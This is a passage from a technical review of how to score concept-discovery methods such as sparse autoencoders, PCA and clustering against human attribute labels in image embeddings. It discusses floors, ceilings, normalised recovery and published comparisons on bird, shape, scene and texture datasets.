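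Two features of this check could make names look better than they are. First, GPT-4.1 both proposed and judged most of the names, so it could make the same mistake twice. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL, proposed names of similar quality on the faces, but GPT-4.1 still judged them. Second, the test sets contained equal numbers of active and inactive images. A name that applies to 90% of the active images and 10% of the inactive ones has an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set, but would have an F1 of 0.26 on a collection where the concept is active on 2% of the images.

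Even when a concept's name is well verified, someone must still decide whether "streaked underparts" counts as "striped belly". Comparing the concept's activations with image-level labels, where they exist, avoids that decision. Names are more useful for concepts that match no attribute, such as birds held in people's hands, because the labels can't identify them.

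## Setting the ceiling and the floor

A raw matching score is hard to interpret on its own. Stein and colleagues tested how well a linear model could recognise combinations such as "small and white" from the scores of the two separate concepts, measured by average precision. Random directions scored 0.64 on CLEVR's coloured shapes with a vision transformer and 0.45 on 261 CUB photographs with CLIP, while the attribute means scored 1.00 and 0.81. A method that scored 0.65 would therefore be barely above random on CLEVR, but more than halfway from random to the attribute means on CUB.

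### Normalised recovery

Normalised recovery puts a score on a scale between the floor and the ceiling:

normalised recovery = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means that the method did no better than meaningless concepts, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as if it had used the labels. In this invented example, two attributes have the same F1:

| | Score | Floor | Ceiling | Normalised recovery |
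|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Brown wings | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Brown wings are common in this collection. If 43% of the photographs show them, a concept that fires on every photograph has an F1 of 0.60. Striped bellies are rarer and harder to recognize, so even a probe trained on the labels gets an F1 of only 0.70, and the method has recovered most of what it could.

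The three numbers must be computed on the same photographs, with the same measure and matching rule. If the rule lets a method combine three latents, it must also allow combinations of three meaningless concepts.

The ratio becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. In the earlier example of "white", the gap was 0.066, so a change of 0.01 in the score would move normalised recovery by 0.15. It is therefore best to report the score, floor and ceiling beside the ratio, and to leave out attributes whose gap is no larger than the noise. A median over attributes is also safer than a mean, which one attribute with a tiny gap could dominate.

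### The attribute mean and the linear probe

An attribute mean is the average embedding of all training photographs that have the attribute, minus the average embedding of the whole collection. Without the subtraction, the directions for white birds and brown birds would be nearly identical, because both would mostly reflect what all bird photographs have in common. The attribute mean needs no training and works with few examples. But it also includes whatever else the photographs with the attribute share, and it doesn't account for how the numbers in an embedding vary together.

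A linear probe learns a weight for every number in the embedding:

probability of the attribute = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the embedding, w holds the weights, b is an offset and σ is the same function as in the one-variable probe. Klotz and colleagues trained one such probe per attribute, turned its output into yes or no, and scored it the same way they scored the latents. The only assumption is that a flat boundary can separate the photographs with the attribute from the rest.

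An invented example shows why the probe usually scores higher. Each embedding has two numbers. White plumage and sunlight both raise the first number, but only sunlight raises the second.

| Photograph | Embedding | Score along the attribute mean | Score from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White bird in sun | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| White bird in shade | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Brown bird in sun | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
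| Brown bird in shade | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The white birds average (2, 1) and the brown birds average (1, 1), so the attribute mean points along the first number alone. It therefore ranks the brown bird in the sun above the white bird in the shade. The probe can subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the sunlight and separates the white birds from the brown birds perfectly.

The same flexibility lets a probe use clues that have nothing to do with the attribute. If water helps predict "white" in the training photographs, the probe will give it some weight, and the ceiling will be too high for a concept that responds only to plumage.

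### Why a method can exceed both ceilings

Neither ceiling is a strict upper bound. In another test, Stein and colleagues rebuilt each embedding as a weighted sum of only the concepts that matched the image's labelled attributes, then measured the remaining distance. On the bird subset, the distance was 0.545 with random directions, 0.462 with the attribute means and 0.459 with the concepts from their own method, CCE. Lower is better for this measure, but the normalised recovery formula still applies and gives CCE a score of 1.04.

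CCE's result had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the comparison on the birds is effectively a tie. The difference was clearer on a set of true and false statements embedded by the language model Llama 2, where CCE scored 3.689 (standard deviation 0.002) and the attribute means scored 3.743. This can happen because an average embedding isn't necessarily the direction that best reconstructs individual embeddings.

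A discovered concept can beat a linear probe too, especially when the attribute is rare. If a probe has 768 weights and its training set has only 70 photographs of blue bellies, it may fit peculiarities of those photographs and do worse on new ones. A discovery method uses no labels, so it can't overfit to them in this way.

A coalition of latents can also represent a boundary that a linear probe can't. Suppose the striped birds form two groups on opposite sides of the plain ones. Two latents joined by OR could cover both groups, but no single flat boundary would separate them from the plain birds.

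If the measure is F1, the probe's threshold also matters. With a probability threshold of 0.5, a probe may almost never predict an attribute that appears in 2% of photographs, even if it ranks the photographs well. Choosing the probe's threshold on the training photographs, as one does for the concepts, avoids an artificially low ceiling. If normalised recovery is still above 1, researchers should report the actual value rather than cap it at 1.

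### Human agreement as a third ceiling

Labelling errors limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose workers marked a white crown in 100 of 1,000 photographs, were wrong in half of those, and missed a white crown in 9 of the other 900. These error rates are close to those that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found for white crowns in CUB. A perfect detector would fire on the 59 photographs that show a white crown, of which 50 would be labelled as showing one. Measured against the labels, its precision would be 0.85, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.63.

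One can estimate this ceiling by having a careful second person relabel a sample of photographs, then treating the new labels as a discovered concept and scoring them against the old ones. If the sample contains equal numbers of "present" and "absent" labels, the counts need reweighting to match the full collection. CUB's original labels can't provide the estimate alone, because only one worker labelled each photograph. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that label quality limits the matching score, but they calculate only the probe's ceiling.

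Human agreement isn't a strict upper bound either. Two careless workers may agree less with each other than a perfect detector agrees with either of them. A probe trained on the workers' labels can also learn their mistakes. If they often mark a white crown when the bird has only a white eyebrow, the probe will tend to do the same and match the labels better than a perfect detector would. A probe that scores well above human agreement is therefore a warning that the labels contain systematic errors.

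### Four kinds of floor

| Floor | What is random | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The concepts | The method found more than arbitrary directions pick up |
| Untrained SAE | The weights of the autoencoder | Training the autoencoder helped |
| Shuffled labels | Which photographs have the attribute | The match is more than luck |
| Untrained network | The weights of the network under test | Training the network helped |

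Random directions are the simplest floor. The evaluator draws as many random vectors as the method returned concepts and matches them to the attributes by the same rule. Their score depends heavily on the measure. On the bird subset, Stein and colleagues' random vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the attribute means, but they still gave an average precision of 0.45 for combinations of attributes.

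Random directions can rank images well because embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. If embeddings varied equally along all 768 axes, the best of 500 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to the true one. If nearly all the variation lies along five axes, only the part of each random direction within those five affects the ranking, and the best of 500 has a similarity of about 0.95 to the true direction within those axes. A stricter version of this floor draws random vectors with the same covariance as the embeddings, so that they favour the directions along which the images differ most.

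**Shuffled labels** measure how well the search scores by luck alone. This test randomly reassigns an attribute's labels among the photographs and repeats the whole search. The average ROC-AUC on held-out photographs should then be 0.5. A clearly higher average means that information has leaked between those photographs and the ones used in the search.

Shuffling the labels only within each species gives a stricter floor. In the earlier example, a detector for marsh gulls had an ROC-AUC of 0.95 for hooked bills. This shuffle leaves each species with as many hooked bills as before, so the detector still scores 0.95. Its score equals the floor, which shows that it has no information about bills beyond the species.

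### Why an untrained autoencoder scores higher when it is larger

An untrained SAE has random weights but the same size and sparsity rule as the trained one. Klotz and colleagues found that the untrained SAE's F1 rose steadily as they increased the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents. This happened on CUB and COCO, with both CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings.

The best score rises by chance as the number of candidate latents grows. For an attribute present in 50 of 2,500 photographs, the best of 128 unrelated latents would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the best of 4,096. The effect is probably larger in a real test, because untrained latents also pick up some of the structure in the embeddings.

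Without a correction, a larger dictionary could thus seem better even if it had learned nothing more. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score:

adjusted score = F1 of the trained SAE − F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size

With this adjustment, two of the four SAE types scored best on CUB with CLIP at 512 latents or fewer. But the adjustment doesn't account for the ceiling. A gain of 0.10 over the floor could be most of the possible gain for one attribute and a small part of it for another. Dividing this gain by the gap between the floor and the probe's score would make the attributes comparable.

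The floor in their plots comes from an untrained TopK SAE. Other SAE types may fire on more or fewer images before training, which changes F1. It would be fairer to give each type its own floor, averaged over several random initializations.

### Popular metrics that fail the same check

A metric for interpretability should be lower for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues checked this with CLIP embeddings of CUB and COCO. They compared trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE, and random activations that had no connection with the images. Three existing metrics had trouble:

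- **The monosemanticity score (MS)** measures how similar the images that strongly activate a latent are to one another. It hardly distinguished the three conditions on either image set.
- **The feature monosemanticity score (FMS)** trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled attributes. It separated trained from untrained SAEs on COCO but not on CUB.
- **CKNNA** measures whether images that are close together in the original embeddings remain close together in the latents. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

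CKNNA's failure makes sense because random projections tend to preserve distances fairly well. An SAE can keep similar images together without any latent that a person would recognise. MS may fail because CLIP already places similar images close together, so even a random direction can have top images that look alike.

The matching scores passed the check on both image sets, with one latent per attribute and with coalitions of up to three. Klotz and colleagues had to use the unadjusted scores here, because subtracting the untrained score would have guaranteed a pass. The check is a slightly harsh test of MS and FMS, because it averages them over all latents, and they were not designed to rate a whole SAE. They could still be useful for comparing individual latents, but a high average on CUB is no evidence that training the SAE achieved anything.

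### Partly random autoencoders

An SAE with entirely random weights is an easy opponent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used harder ones, in which one part of the SAE stays random while the rest learns:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions that the latents add to the reconstruction stay random, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
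- **Frozen encoder:** The patterns that activate the latents stay random, and the SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main results concern the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The best partly random SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on how well a language model could describe their latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits of the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). The test most like attribute matching picks one latent for each labelled category of text and trains a probe on it. Accuracy on that test was 0.69 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

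These results don't mean that random concepts are as good as learned ones. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-latent test, and in all 30 on reconstruction. The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

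The one-latent test may also be too noisy to show whether training helps. Across three random seeds, the fully trained SAE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost as large as its lead of 0.029 over the best partly random SAE, and the lead was not statistically significant. Chanin, also working with a language model, found similar tests noisy. The small lead is therefore only weak evidence for or against a benefit from training.

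Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional embeddings built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The directions in this data occur independently, unlike the attributes of birds, but TopK was also the best of the four on a different artificial benchmark with correlated features. If real embeddings behave similarly, a method could reconstruct them well and still miss most rare attributes.

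Korznikov and colleagues checked a vision network only informally, by looking at the images that activated trained and random SAEs at four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents at two of the layers had a clearer meaning, but many at the other two were ambiguous. They didn't compare the latents with attribute labels, so the result doesn't contradict the clear difference that Klotz and colleagues found. Klotz and colleagues used only a fully untrained SAE as their floor. Adding an SAE with a frozen decoder, trained on the same photographs, would show how much of the matching score depends on learning the right directions.

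### What an untrained network can already do

The last of the four floors replaces the network under test with an untrained network of the same architecture. It also matters for the ceiling, because a probe can do surprisingly well on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that high probe accuracy can come from any rich enough set of features, including random ones.

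An untrained network turns each image into hundreds of random, non-linear functions of its pixels. A probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, using learned weights, and with enough functions such a sum can approximate any reasonably smooth quantity. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this in which the sufficient number of features grows with the quantity's complexity. In a simulation with two hidden numbers, an untrained network with about 100 outputs was enough for a probe to recover both almost perfectly.

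The proof applies to very large sets of features, so they also tested how far the problem extends to real networks. They compared the encoder DINOv3 with untrained copies of it, using R², the share of the variation in an attribute that the probe predicts. One test used drawings of a single cartoon face with 15 adjustable properties. The probe predicted the face's position, size and skin colour about as well from the untrained network as from the trained one, with R² above 0.85. For eye colour and the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 with the untrained network and between 0.67 and 0.99 with the trained one.

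Other image sets gave mixed results:

| Images | Attributes | R², trained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Colours, size and viewing angle, among others | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Drawn scenes | Positions of people and animals | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| dSprites | Position, size and rotation | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | 40 facial attributes | 0.39 | 0.07 |

On 3D Shapes, a probe on the raw pixels of shrunken images reached 0.998, so reading "red object" from a network's embeddings of these images is not evidence that the network learned anything about colour. The overall colour and size of large, plain objects seem most affected by this problem, and small details such as eyes seem least affected. A belly pattern is probably closer to the eyes than to the skin colour in this respect, but this should be checked by running the untrained network.

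The probe's settings can change this comparison a lot. On the drawn scenes, the untrained network's R² was only 0.33 when Kutluozen and colleagues used the same fixed penalty on large weights for both networks, but 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to find the best setting. The untrained features vary much less, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and a fixed penalty puts them at a disadvantage. The CelebA figures come from a fixed penalty, so the true gap there may be smaller.

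### Reverse predictivity and the probe as a ceiling

An accurate probe shows that an attribute is readable, but it gives no indication of how much of the embedding has to do with the attribute. Reverse predictivity measures this by predicting in the other direction, from the attributes to the embedding:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the embedding from the attributes) / (total variance of the embedding)

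Suppose an embedding has 768 axes with equal variance. Twelve of them each encode a different attribute, and the other 756 are unrelated to these attributes. A probe can read every attribute perfectly, but the attributes predict only 12/768 of the embedding's variance, or 1.6%.

Reverse predictivity has its own ceiling, because twelve attributes can't explain more variance than the twelve largest principal components. On one style of the drawn scenes, the positions explained 21% of the variance in DINOv3's embeddings out of a possible 61%, or about 35% of the ceiling. The untrained network reached 5% of its ceiling. On CelebA, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and their untrained copies reached 7% to 11%.

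A higher reverse R² doesn't always mean a better network. On 3D Shapes, it was 0.67 for the untrained network and 0.11 for the trained one, probably because the labelled properties account for most of the differences between such plain images. Changing how the properties were encoded as numbers reversed which network scored higher. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against using the measure to rank encoders.

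For a single yes-or-no attribute, reverse R² follows directly from the attribute means:

reverse R² = p(1 − p) × ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance of the embedding)

Here p is the share of photographs with the attribute, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of the photographs with and without it. If two attributes shift the average embedding by the same distance, one present in 2% of the photographs explains about a thirteenth as much variance as one present in half of them.

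The probe remains a reasonable ceiling for what a linear method could read from the embeddings. But most discovery methods search for concepts that explain a lot of variance, and a probe can succeed on an attribute that explains almost none. A method's normalised recovery against the probe may therefore be low because the attribute explains so little variance, and reporting the attribute's reverse R² lets readers check this. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network also helps. If the ceiling is just as high there, recovering the attribute shows that it was visible in the images, but the network's training may have had nothing to do with it.

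## What comparisons of methods have found

The table lists four comparisons of discovery methods by how well their concepts match human labels. Two include both a ceiling and a floor for the scores. The other two include neither, so they show which method scored higher but not how much of the possible score it reached.

| Comparison | Networks | Images and labels | Main score | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
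| Stein and colleagues | CLIP, a vision transformer, ResNet-50 | 1,001 CLEVR images (colour, shape); 261 CUB photographs (colour, size) | Average precision for pairs of attributes | Attribute means | Random directions |
| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | CUB (312 attributes); COCO (80 kinds of object) | F1 | Linear probes | Untrained SAE |
| Beattie and colleagues | DINOv3, Perception Encoder | ADE20K (151 categories) | Average precision | None | None |
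| Choi and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | Six image sets, one of them textures | Average precision | None | None |

A fifth comparison, by Rocchi and colleagues, uses the concepts of a bottleneck model in place of labels.

### Coloured shapes and 261 birds

In the comparison by Stein and colleagues, each CLEVR image shows a single red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. The comparison also uses images of birds, which are brown, white or black and small, medium or large. The main score is a linear model's average precision in recognising combinations such as "small and white" from the two separate concepts.

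The table gives the average over all combinations, with normalised recovery in brackets. CCE is the team's own method.

| | CLEVR, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | CLEVR, vision transformer | CLEVR, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute means (ceiling) | 1.000 | 0.808 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CCE | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.648 (0.56) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.92) |
| PCA | 0.981 (0.96) | 0.663 (0.60) | 0.90 (0.72) | 0.90 (0.87) |
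| Dictionary learning | 0.891 (0.75) | 0.650 (0.56) | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.71 (0.37) |
| Clustering (ACE) | 0.834 (0.62) | 0.651 (0.57) | 0.70 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.53) |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 (0.49) | 0.629 (0.51) | 0.76 (0.33) | 0.64 (0.18) |
| Random directions (floor) | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

CCE ranks first on the coloured shapes with all three networks but fourth on the birds. The shapes suit it unusually well because the team set it to look for groups of three concepts, and there were three colours and three shapes. On the birds it looked for groups of five, although there were only three colours and three sizes.

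The order of the methods on the birds is also somewhat uncertain. Clustering, dictionary learning and CCE scored within 0.003 of one another, but their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01. PCA's lead over clustering is only 0.012. The floor is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.079. Shifting it by one standard deviation in either direction would put PCA's normalised recovery between 0.49 and 0.67, but wouldn't change the order of the methods.

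The ResNet-50 results in the last column are probably the closest of these to a test of an ordinary classifier, since ResNet-50 is usually an ImageNet classifier. CCE and PCA are still the two best methods there, but the ranking of the other three depends on the network. Clustering ranks last on the vision transformer and third on ResNet-50.

### Scores for single attributes

Averages over combinations hide which attributes a method found. Stein and colleagues also give the ROC-AUC of the best concept for each colour, each shape and each of the nine combinations. These are the results for CLIP on CLEVR:

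| Method | Colours | Shapes | Combinations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| PCA | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.93 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.76–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96 |
| Clustering (ACE) | 0.75–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.79–0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All five methods found the shapes almost perfectly, but only CCE and PCA found the colours. (The paper has two columns labelled ACE. The table uses the first. In the second, shapes reach only 0.74 to 0.83 and colours 0.71 to 0.75, so clustering is weak on colours whichever column is right.)

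The ranking reverses in the last column. Semi-NMF and clustering, which did badly on colours, have single concepts that detect combinations such as "green cube" very well, and CCE is last. CCE's score is not a failure, because its average of 0.91 is close to what separate detectors for colours and shapes should get. If all nine combinations are equally common, a perfect detector for "red" has an ROC-AUC of 0.875 on "red sphere", since it ranks red spheres above the six combinations that aren't red but level with red cubes and red cylinders.

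A perfect detector for red spheres alone would score 0.67 on "red", so the 0.75 to 0.80 that clustering and dictionary learning reached on colours is not far above what a concept for one coloured shape would score. Which method scores best depends on whether the list of attributes contains "red" or "red sphere". CUB's list contains both kinds of entry; "yellow belly", for example, combines a colour with a body part.

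On the vision transformer, dictionary learning and semi-NMF again found every shape, with ROC-AUCs of at least 0.999, but reached only 0.63 to 0.72 on colours. PCA scored at least 0.92 on every colour and shape. Clustering did poorly on shapes too (0.61 to 0.74), so its success with shapes on CLIP may not carry over to other networks.

For the birds, only the ceiling is safe to use, since some of the other rows in the ROC-AUC table look mislabelled. The attribute means reached the following scores:

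| Brown | White | Black | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.847 |

Even the simplest supervised method can read the colours and "small" almost perfectly from CLIP's embeddings. It does less well on "large", so a discovery method that scored 0.80 on "large" would be much closer to its ceiling than one that scored 0.80 on "brown".

The methods rank differently on the same bird images under other measures. PCA had the best average precision, but its directions were the furthest from the attribute means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.50. CCE was closest at 0.77, followed by clustering at 0.72, semi-NMF at 0.70 and dictionary learning at 0.66.

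Stein and colleagues then trained a classifier on the full CUB collection to name the species from the concept scores, without testing attributes. CCE was best again, with 76.5% accuracy, and PCA was the worst of the five methods, with 72.7%. A researcher using species accuracy as a substitute for attribute recovery would have ranked PCA last, although it did best on the bird attributes.

### Four kinds of sparse autoencoder on all of CUB

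The comparison by Klotz and colleagues is much closer to a full test of attribute recovery because it uses all 312 CUB attributes, but it covers only SAEs. The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU versions on whole-image embeddings, with dictionary sizes doubling from 128 to 4,096 latents. They set the first three types to 32 active latents per image, about the number of attributes a CUB photograph has.

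The scores are F1 minus the untrained floor, averaged over the attributes. Most results appear only as curves, which show the order of the methods but can't be used to calculate normalised recovery precisely.

Coalitions of up to three latents beat the best single latent for every SAE type, on both CUB and COCO. The advantage on CUB was larger with DINOv2, where single latents scored low at every dictionary size. With CLIP, even the coalitions scored well below the linear probes on CUB. This gap is the clearest evidence so far that a network's embeddings can contain attributes that SAEs don't return as usable concepts.

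The best dictionary size on CUB varied widely between types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs did best with 256 latents, BatchTopK with 512 and TopK with 2,048, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. The peaks came at the same sizes with CLIP and DINOv2, so they are unlikely to be specific to one network, though they could be specific to CUB.

CUB's standard training split has only 5,994 photographs, so the largest SAEs had about two latents for every three photographs. As the dictionaries grew, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs became worse at reconstructing new CUB embeddings, which is a sign of overfitting. With CLIP on COCO, a far more varied collection, both types' matching scores stayed level or kept rising with dictionary size instead of peaking early. A recommendation such as "use 256 latents for a Matryoshka SAE" therefore applies at most to small bird collections.

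The CUB score also depended on the number of active latents per image. With TopK SAEs of 1,024 latents on CLIP, it was best at 16 or 32 and fell sharply at 64 and 128. A comparison that fixed this number at 128 could make a good SAE type look poor.

The type of SAE that scored highest depended on the network. The highest score overall on CUB came from the JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents, using DINOv2. The best scores for JumpReLU and TopK were slightly higher with DINOv2 than with CLIP, while those for BatchTopK and Matryoshka were lower. But Klotz and colleagues used a large version of CLIP and a small version of DINOv2, so these differences may be due as much to the size of the network as to its training.

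Scores on COCO were higher than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to its shorter list of broad, clearly distinct categories. With CLIP, enlarging the Matryoshka SAE from 256 to 2,048 latents raised its score for coalitions of up to ten from 0.34 to 0.40. Success with giraffes and umbrellas is encouraging, but it says little about striped bellies. Even the CUB results leave that question open, because the team averaged over all the attributes. One SAE type could be better at colours and another at patterns without any sign of it in the average. (Edited images change the picture again, especially for large TopK dictionaries.)

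### Sparse autoencoders against older methods

Unlike these two studies, the ADE20K test by Beattie and colleagues compared modern SAEs with PCA and clustering on a large scale. They fitted every method to DINOv3 embeddings of ImageNet patches, then searched for the best single concept for each category, such as "person" or "toilet".

The middle column below gives average precision, averaged over the categories. The last column gives the number of categories, out of 151, for which at least one concept reached an average precision of 0.3 or more.

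| Method | Average precision | Categories found |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 4 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.088 | 12 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 12 |
| Standard SAE | 0.224 | 40 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 61 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 87 |

The standard SAE found more than three times as many categories as PCA, and the best SAE found seven times as many. The top images showed that the best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads and that the best PCA component for "toilet" had no obvious meaning. The standard SAE had a good latent for both categories. Semi-NMF also found both, despite its low average.

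The SAEs had an advantage over PCA because they had more candidates, with 16,384 latents compared with 256 components. PCA had little room for a separate component for each of the 151 categories, since all its components had to be at right angles to each other. But the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the result, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst.

The comparison has no baseline score for meaningless concepts, so it is hard to say how much of the SAEs' score a large set of them would have reached. A random ordering of the patches gives an average precision of about 0.007, since each patch has one of 151 labels, but the best of 16,384 random directions would score higher. There is also no estimate of the best score a single direction could achieve, so it is unclear whether 0.389 is nearly all of that or only half.

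The choice of network mattered more than the choice between PCA and a standard SAE. When Beattie and colleagues applied the recipe from the last row to Perception Encoder, a network trained on images and their captions, average precision fell from 0.389 to 0.110 and the number of categories fell from 87 to 14. This result was barely better than that of PCA on DINOv3. The layer also mattered. For Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv3, average precision rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24, the last layer.

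In the same team's butterfly experiment, which depended on small differences in wing colour and markings, layer 22 separated the subspecies better than layer 24. The previous result therefore should not settle which layer to use for attributes.

### A comparison that includes textures

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared their sparse-coding method, ConSDL, with six kinds of SAE. They trained all seven on ImageNet and tested them on six sets of photographs, two labelled for everyday objects and one each for scenes, food, facial emotions and textures (DTD).

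For each category, they used 50 training images to pick the latents whose average activation differed most between images inside and outside the category. They used the activation as the score when testing one latent, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations when testing five. The figures below are average precision over all six sets, for dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active at a time.

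| Method | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

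MP-SAE chooses its active latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. It was the best method with five latents on both networks. ConSDL was best with one latent on CLIP but second from last with five on DINOv2. Most other differences between methods are small. They are often larger than the variation between three training runs (at most 0.02), but a different choice of image sets could easily reverse them.

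iSAE's low one-latent score probably reflects the scoring more than its concepts. Unlike the other SAEs in the table, iSAE lets latents take negative values, so the positive and negative values of one latent can represent different things. The one-latent test ignores the sign and mixes the two. The regression on five latents can use the sign, and iSAE's score on it doubles to 0.50 on CLIP and 0.47 on DINOv2.

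The methods' texture scores are closer together than their average scores. On CLIP with one latent, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE all scored 0.48 on textures but ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 on ImageNet's object categories. The SAEs that did better on objects were therefore no better at capturing a texture in a single latent. With five latents, the four methods scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on textures.

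Average precision tends to be higher for common labels, and each texture is about 20 times as common in DTD as each object category is in ImageNet, so the higher scores on textures don't prove that textures are easier than objects. There is also no probe to show how well CLIP's embeddings separate the textures, which makes the four equal scores of 0.48 hard to interpret. They would mean success if the best possible score for one direction were about 0.5, but a weakness shared by all four methods if it were 0.9.

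Each DTD picture also shows mainly one texture, often filling the whole frame, so a method doesn't have to find a small striped area among feathers, leaves and sky, as it might in a photo of a bird.

### Comparing latents with a supervised model

To test whether SAE latents can reproduce a bottleneck concept v, Rocchi and colleagues look for weights on the latent directions d₁, d₂ and so on that give

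v ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ, with every α ≥ 0

The directions that such sums can produce form what they call a concept cone. If v lies inside the SAE's cone, the SAE contains the concept in this sense. This criterion is less strict than requiring a single matching latent. Unlike in a coalition joined by OR, latents can contribute different amounts.

Checking only whether a concept lies in the cone of a dictionary's latents is far too generous a test. In a 768-dimensional embedding, the cone of 1,536 random directions fills the whole space half of the time, and the cone of 3,072 almost always does. The cone of an untrained dictionary with 3,072 latents would therefore almost always contain every bottleneck concept, along with every meaningless direction. The test is informative only when a few latents are enough, so Rocchi and colleagues measure the number of latents needed as well as the quality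 of the fit. They also compare activations across images, and they show that none of their measures is sufficient by itself.

One comparison found that SAEs agree best with the bottleneck models at an intermediate level of parsimony. This is consistent with Klotz and colleagues, who found that the match on CUB was best with 16 or 32 active latents. The two results don't completely confirm each other, because an SAE could also agree closely with a bottleneck model by reproducing its shortcuts.

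### Where the results agree and conflict

Using several latents per attribute helped in both studies that tried it. Klotz and colleagues found that coalitions of latents beat single latents for all four SAE types, and Choi and colleagues found that moving from one latent to five improved all seven methods they tested. Part of the gain in Choi and colleagues' study comes from the labels, which were used to fit the regression weights. Klotz and colleagues also used labels to choose the latents in each coalition, but they fitted no weights and chose coalitions for the untrained SAE in the same way. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that SAEs spread attributes over several latents.

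On images of real birds, discovery methods scored well short of the supervised upper bounds. For combined attributes, PCA closed about 60% of the gap between the scores of random directions and attribute means, and SAEs on CLIP scored well below the probes. All the near-perfect scores came from images of plain coloured shapes.

How well an SAE reconstructed embeddings was a poor guide to how many human-named categories it found. On DINOv3, the Matryoshka SAE left 59% of the variance in ImageNet embeddings unexplained, compared with 17% for the standard SAE, but it found 61 ADE20K categories while the standard SAE found 40.

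Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat standard ones in the comparison by Beattie and colleagues, but Choi and colleagues found them worse than standard SAEs on both networks. Each ranking may be right for its own setting, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the conflict. They used different networks and labels, and one scored patches while the other scored whole images. The Matryoshka SAE that did well had an average of 6.5 active latents per patch, compared with about 128 for the one that did badly.

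PCA's ranking changes just as much. It was second only to CCE on coloured shapes, which had six attributes to find, but far behind SAEs on ADE20K, which had 151 categories. A method with few concepts, all at right angles to each other, can do well on a short list of attributes but have too few concepts to cover a long one.

Converting the results to normalised recovery wouldn't produce a common ranking either. Stein and colleagues used different ceilings and floors from Klotz and colleagues, so the same concept could have a recovery of 0.9 on one scale and 0.6 on the other. Results from the other two comparisons can't be converted.

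The most obvious gap is on CUB, where none of these comparisons shows whether an SAE recovers an attribute such as "striped belly" better than PCA does. Stein and colleagues tested PCA, clustering and semi-NMF there, but only on three colours and three sizes of whole birds. Klotz and colleagues tested hundreds of attributes of individual body parts, but only with SAEs.

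## Checking a match by changing one attribute in the image

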